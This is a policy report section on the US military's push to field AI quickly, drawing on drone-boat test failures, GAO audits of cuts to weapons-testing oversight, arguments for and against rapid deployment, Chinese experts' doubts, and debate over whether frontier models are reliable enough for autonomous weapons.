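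Several autonomous systems had serious failures during US tests in 2025. In July, a software fault stopped a Navy drone boat off California. A second drone boat then hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while being towed and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters reported both accidents and attributed them to software failures and human error.

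The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using software from the defence company Anduril had failed during a Navy exercise in May. The boats rejected commands and shut down as a safety measure, which left them drifting. Sailors warned that this could have killed people. In August, a test of an Anduril system for destroying drones started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

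Anduril said that such failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly. That is partly fair, because tests are supposed to find faults, and a company that reports no failures may not be testing hard enough. But the boats' shutdown also shows that an unsuitable fallback can be dangerous. Stopping is often safe for a delivery robot on a pavement, but it can be dangerous for a boat surrounded by other vessels.

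### The US policy of speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made speed an official priority. It requires the department to adopt the most advanced new AI models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law.

The presidential memorandum of 5 June reinforced this approach. It called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and again set a target of about a month for deploying new models. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, but doesn't provide money for this or say which office should ensure it.

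Thirty days is long enough for some useful tests. The 299 failure-free runs needed to show 99% reliability come to about ten a day, and software can run many of them automatically. Trials with typical users on realistic missions are much harder to fit into 30 days. If testers build these trials in advance, they could reuse them for each new model, but that requires staff between releases.

The department missed its own July target for showing early results from its priority AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry, who support faster adoption and think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. On 1 May it increased the number of companies approved to supply advanced AI models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

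### What did the auditors find?

The Pentagon has cut the office that oversees operational testing while asking for faster fielding. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the office to eliminate work that the law didn't require and reduce its civilian staff. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes the results of an audit by GAO, the US government's audit agency:

| | Before | After |
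|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes overseen | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, leaves out military staff and the contractors who had supported the office until the order ended their work. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, some in areas of warfare they didn't know well, and that for about two months they couldn't use the contractors' central collection of test data. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in a purchasing route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding.

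The senator opposes the cuts, but the figures are GAO's. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) attributes the shorter list of programmes to several factors, so staff cuts may not explain all of it. The audit covers weapons in general and doesn't identify any AI system that failed because of the cuts, but it found a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office's annual reports, which had made such faults public, were no longer on its website by the end of July.

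A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), looked at how the department tries to make its AI safe and trustworthy. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. GAO examined a selection of uses, including automatic target recognition and AI agents, and found problems with staffing and with coordination between the central AI office and the rest of the department.

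*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the department fix the shortage and define roles in the group meant to settle such problems. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

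### The case for fielding AI quickly

The best argument for fielding AI quickly is that people also die during delays. If a tool would save five soldiers a week, a three-month delay means about 65 more deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody investigates when a soldier dies for lack of a tool that is still being tested.

Existing methods aren't safe either. In 1988, the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. At Minab, people failed to update a database for years. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a public map might have flagged the school. A tool that compares old and new satellite images might also have detected the wall. Waiting for perfect AI could therefore mean keeping a worse system. Pierson makes a similar argument about analysts, whose mistakes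 organisations often tolerate more readily than a model's.

Field use also reveals faults that laboratory tests and exercises miss. Maven's engineers improved their early models by working with users on real missions. Ukrainian companies can find out within days whether a change helps.

Finally, if an enemy learns to defeat a model in six weeks, a six-month test may approve something that no longer works. Pierson warns that Chinese forces are building AI into their command systems and could soon follow movements across a whole region almost in real time, while Americans wait for people to review images one by one.

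#### What are the replies?

Field use reveals faults only if somebody checks the results. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Ukrainian crews usually know whether their drone hit a tank, but a targeting team may not learn that a building it hit was a school, especially if the people who investigate civilian deaths have lost their jobs. Even when investigators find the cause, other users can't learn from it if the findings stay secret.

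Lewis also said that military buyers rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so companies don't build them. Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). That suggests companies respond when customers or politicians care, but it doesn't show that the new features work.

Speed may also help less than its supporters assume. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. By July, the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran, yet the war was still going on in November. Producing targets faster helps little if a shortage of targets, ammunition or political agreement limits the campaign.

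Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed testing can slow adoption. If nobody knows when a model fails, troops may stop trusting it and work around it. They may also trust it too much, particularly when it gives fluent advice with exact coordinates. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts need to know when to question a machine's recommendation, which takes training as well as time.

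Much of the disagreement depends on how widely one mistake could spread. Suppose a month of testing has a 5% chance of finding a serious fault, but 20 people would die because of the delay. The testing saves lives on average only if the fault would have killed more than 400 people (20 / 0.05). A fault in a system that supports 13,000 strikes could kill that many, but a fault in one batch of drone guidance software is unlikely to.

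This favours fast updates for small tools with quick feedback and a person choosing the target, and more testing for systems that many commanders share. Even for those shared systems, a staged release can begin while other tests continue.

#### Doubts among Chinese experts

Some of the strongest warnings about rushing have come from China, the rival that the United States fears falling behind. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 59 articles that Chinese defence experts published between 2017 and 2022. Many of the experts worried that military AI was not trustworthy enough, and that China lacked the data, sensors, secure networks and testing standards it needed. China's armed forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, so they have little combat data of their own for training or testing AI.

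The articles weaken the assumption that an opponent who fields AI first will have AI that works. But they predate the best current models, and experts writing in journals don't decide what the Chinese military buys, so it could still field AI quickly despite their doubts.

### Are frontier models reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, described earlier, was partly about the reliability of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. In February, Amodei said that these models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. But he accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

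Pentagon officials said they had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. They argued that the law and their own policies already governed such weapons, and that a company shouldn't decide how the military may use a product it has bought. They also said that in missile defence, waiting for permission from a person or a supplier could take too long.

Neither side published tests of a frontier model controlling a weapon, but the indirect evidence supports Amodei's caution. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models are better at many tasks, but visual mistakes still caused most of the wrong answers in the Google test described earlier. People can also pass false answers on to commanders. Walker (2026), relaying another outlet's report in *AI-Generated "Intel"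 Nearly Sparked US War With China*, writes that a US analyst relied on an AI model's false claims in an intelligence analysis.

None of this rules out every autonomous weapon. A missile interceptor with a small, specialised model may only have to recognise fast objects coming from one direction over the sea, and testers can check that thoroughly. A frontier model choosing targets in a city would face far more varied situations. To show that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers would need about 3,000 realistic, independent trials without such a mistake, according to the failure-free formula.
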